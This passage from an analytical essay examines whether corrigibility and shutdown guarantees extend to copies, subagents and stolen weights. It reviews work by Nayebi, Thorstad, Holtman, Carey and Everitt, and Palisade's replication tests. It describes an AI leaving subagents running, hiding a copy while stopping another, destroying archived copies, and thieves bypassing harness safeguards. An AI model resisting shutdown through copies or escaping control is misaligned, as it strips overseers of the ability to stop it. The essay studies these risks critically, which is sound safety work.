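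An exact copy of a shutdown-seeking AI would also want to be shut down. But the AI might build a different kind of agent to help it earn its shutdown, and then leave that agent running. Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is a serious problem, because the AI, like human developers, would face the risk that a subagent might not learn the goal it was meant to have. They therefore expect the AI to prefer subagents that also seek shutdown, since these are safer.

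This argument is reasonable if the AI has to train the subagent itself, but weaker when ready-made models are available. In Palisade's replication tests, the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen without training anything. An agent could accept its own shutdown and still leave another company's model running.

It also matters which copies the AI regards as itself. An AI that wanted only its own instance to stop would not object to others continuing. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI might instead regard every copy as itself and try to destroy the world so that no copy could ever run again. Even a less extreme AI of this kind would have a reason to destroy its developer's archived copies.

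### A proof that includes copies

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the most direct attempt to prove that an agent meets all five requirements, including the one about subagents. The agent has five separate scores, in this order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for breaking a safety rule.

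The first result is that, in one round of a version of the off-switch game, the agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. A second theorem extends this to several rounds, in which the agent may start other agents. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its five scores imperfectly.

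The theorem covers copies because Nayebi assumes that every agent the first one starts inherits exactly the same five scores. The proof therefore doesn't show how to make an agent pass on its values. A developer could enforce this inheritance for copies started through its own software, but an agent could get around it by finding another way to start a process.

The other assumptions are also demanding. As stated, the theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than

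2Wγ ÷ (1 − γ)

where W is the largest score the agent can get in a round and γ is how much it values the next round's score compared with this one's. The smallest margin can't exceed the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and W is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which describes an extremely short-sighted agent.

The limit on failures also loosens very quickly as the number of rounds grows. It multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that increases as γ gets smaller. For γ = 1/9, the factor is 10 over two rounds, about 7,400 over five and more than 400 million over ten. Such an agent might still behave well, but the theorem offers little assurance beyond a few rounds unless the agent has learned its scores almost perfectly.

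Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the agent's values, and proves that no test can determine, for every modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that runs a program and does something forbidden only if the program finishes. A test that worked on every agent could therefore be used to determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

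This rules out a test that works for every agent and for all time. It doesn't prevent people from showing that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi shows that a check is feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps, but an escaped copy may run for years on hardware where nobody can inspect it.

### Whether ordinary training might be enough

Perhaps none of these special designs is necessary. Thorstad argues that the best-known theorems about shutdown leave out what an AI learns from being asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when a person asks. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous.

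Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for assuming that every goal that fits an AI's training is equally likely to guide it in a new situation. Real models generalise better than that. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it never came across one in training. If this is right, a model that has learned to accept its own shutdown might also accept the shutdown of its copies without separate training for each case.

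However, Thorstad's argument assumes an AI that cares at least somewhat about what people want and believes what they tell it. He also deliberately sets aside the requirement that an AI preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes. An AI could stop one copy when told to and still have hidden another elsewhere, so developers would need to test whether it accounts for all its copies. Tests of shutdown resistance in current models have mostly checked whether a single agent stopped.

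### When someone else holds the copy

If training has made a model corrigible, an exact copy of its weights is corrigible too. By contrast, a thief can copy the weights without the safeguards in the prompt or the harness. A corrigible model should also be unwilling to escape by copying itself elsewhere.

A copy that would accept shutdown still has to receive the request. Holtman describes a design in which an operations centre regularly sends the agent a message, signed with a secret key, permitting it to keep running. If the messages stop, the agent responds as if someone had pressed the shutdown button. An unmodified copy on a hidden server would then stop without anyone finding it. But as with chips that need a licence, a fault at the centre could stop every legitimate copy too.

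A thief can defeat this by writing a new harness, if the check is in the harness, or by retraining the weights, if the disposition is in the weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model in the same way. Holtman illustrates the general problem with an "Unstoppable Weasel" that gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until the agent's goals are scrambled. No design can keep an agent corrigible in a world that contains such a creature, and a thief with the weights and enough GPUs can do much the same to a model.

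The thief may not even need to retrain the model. Carey and Everitt note that an agent meets their standard only in relation to a particular human. A stolen model might treat the thief as the person in charge, stop when the thief asked, and otherwise help with the thief's plans. This is less dangerous than a model with harmful goals of its own, because the thief can at least stop it. But the thief is a criminal or a foreign government, and the developer's shutdown order would have no effect.
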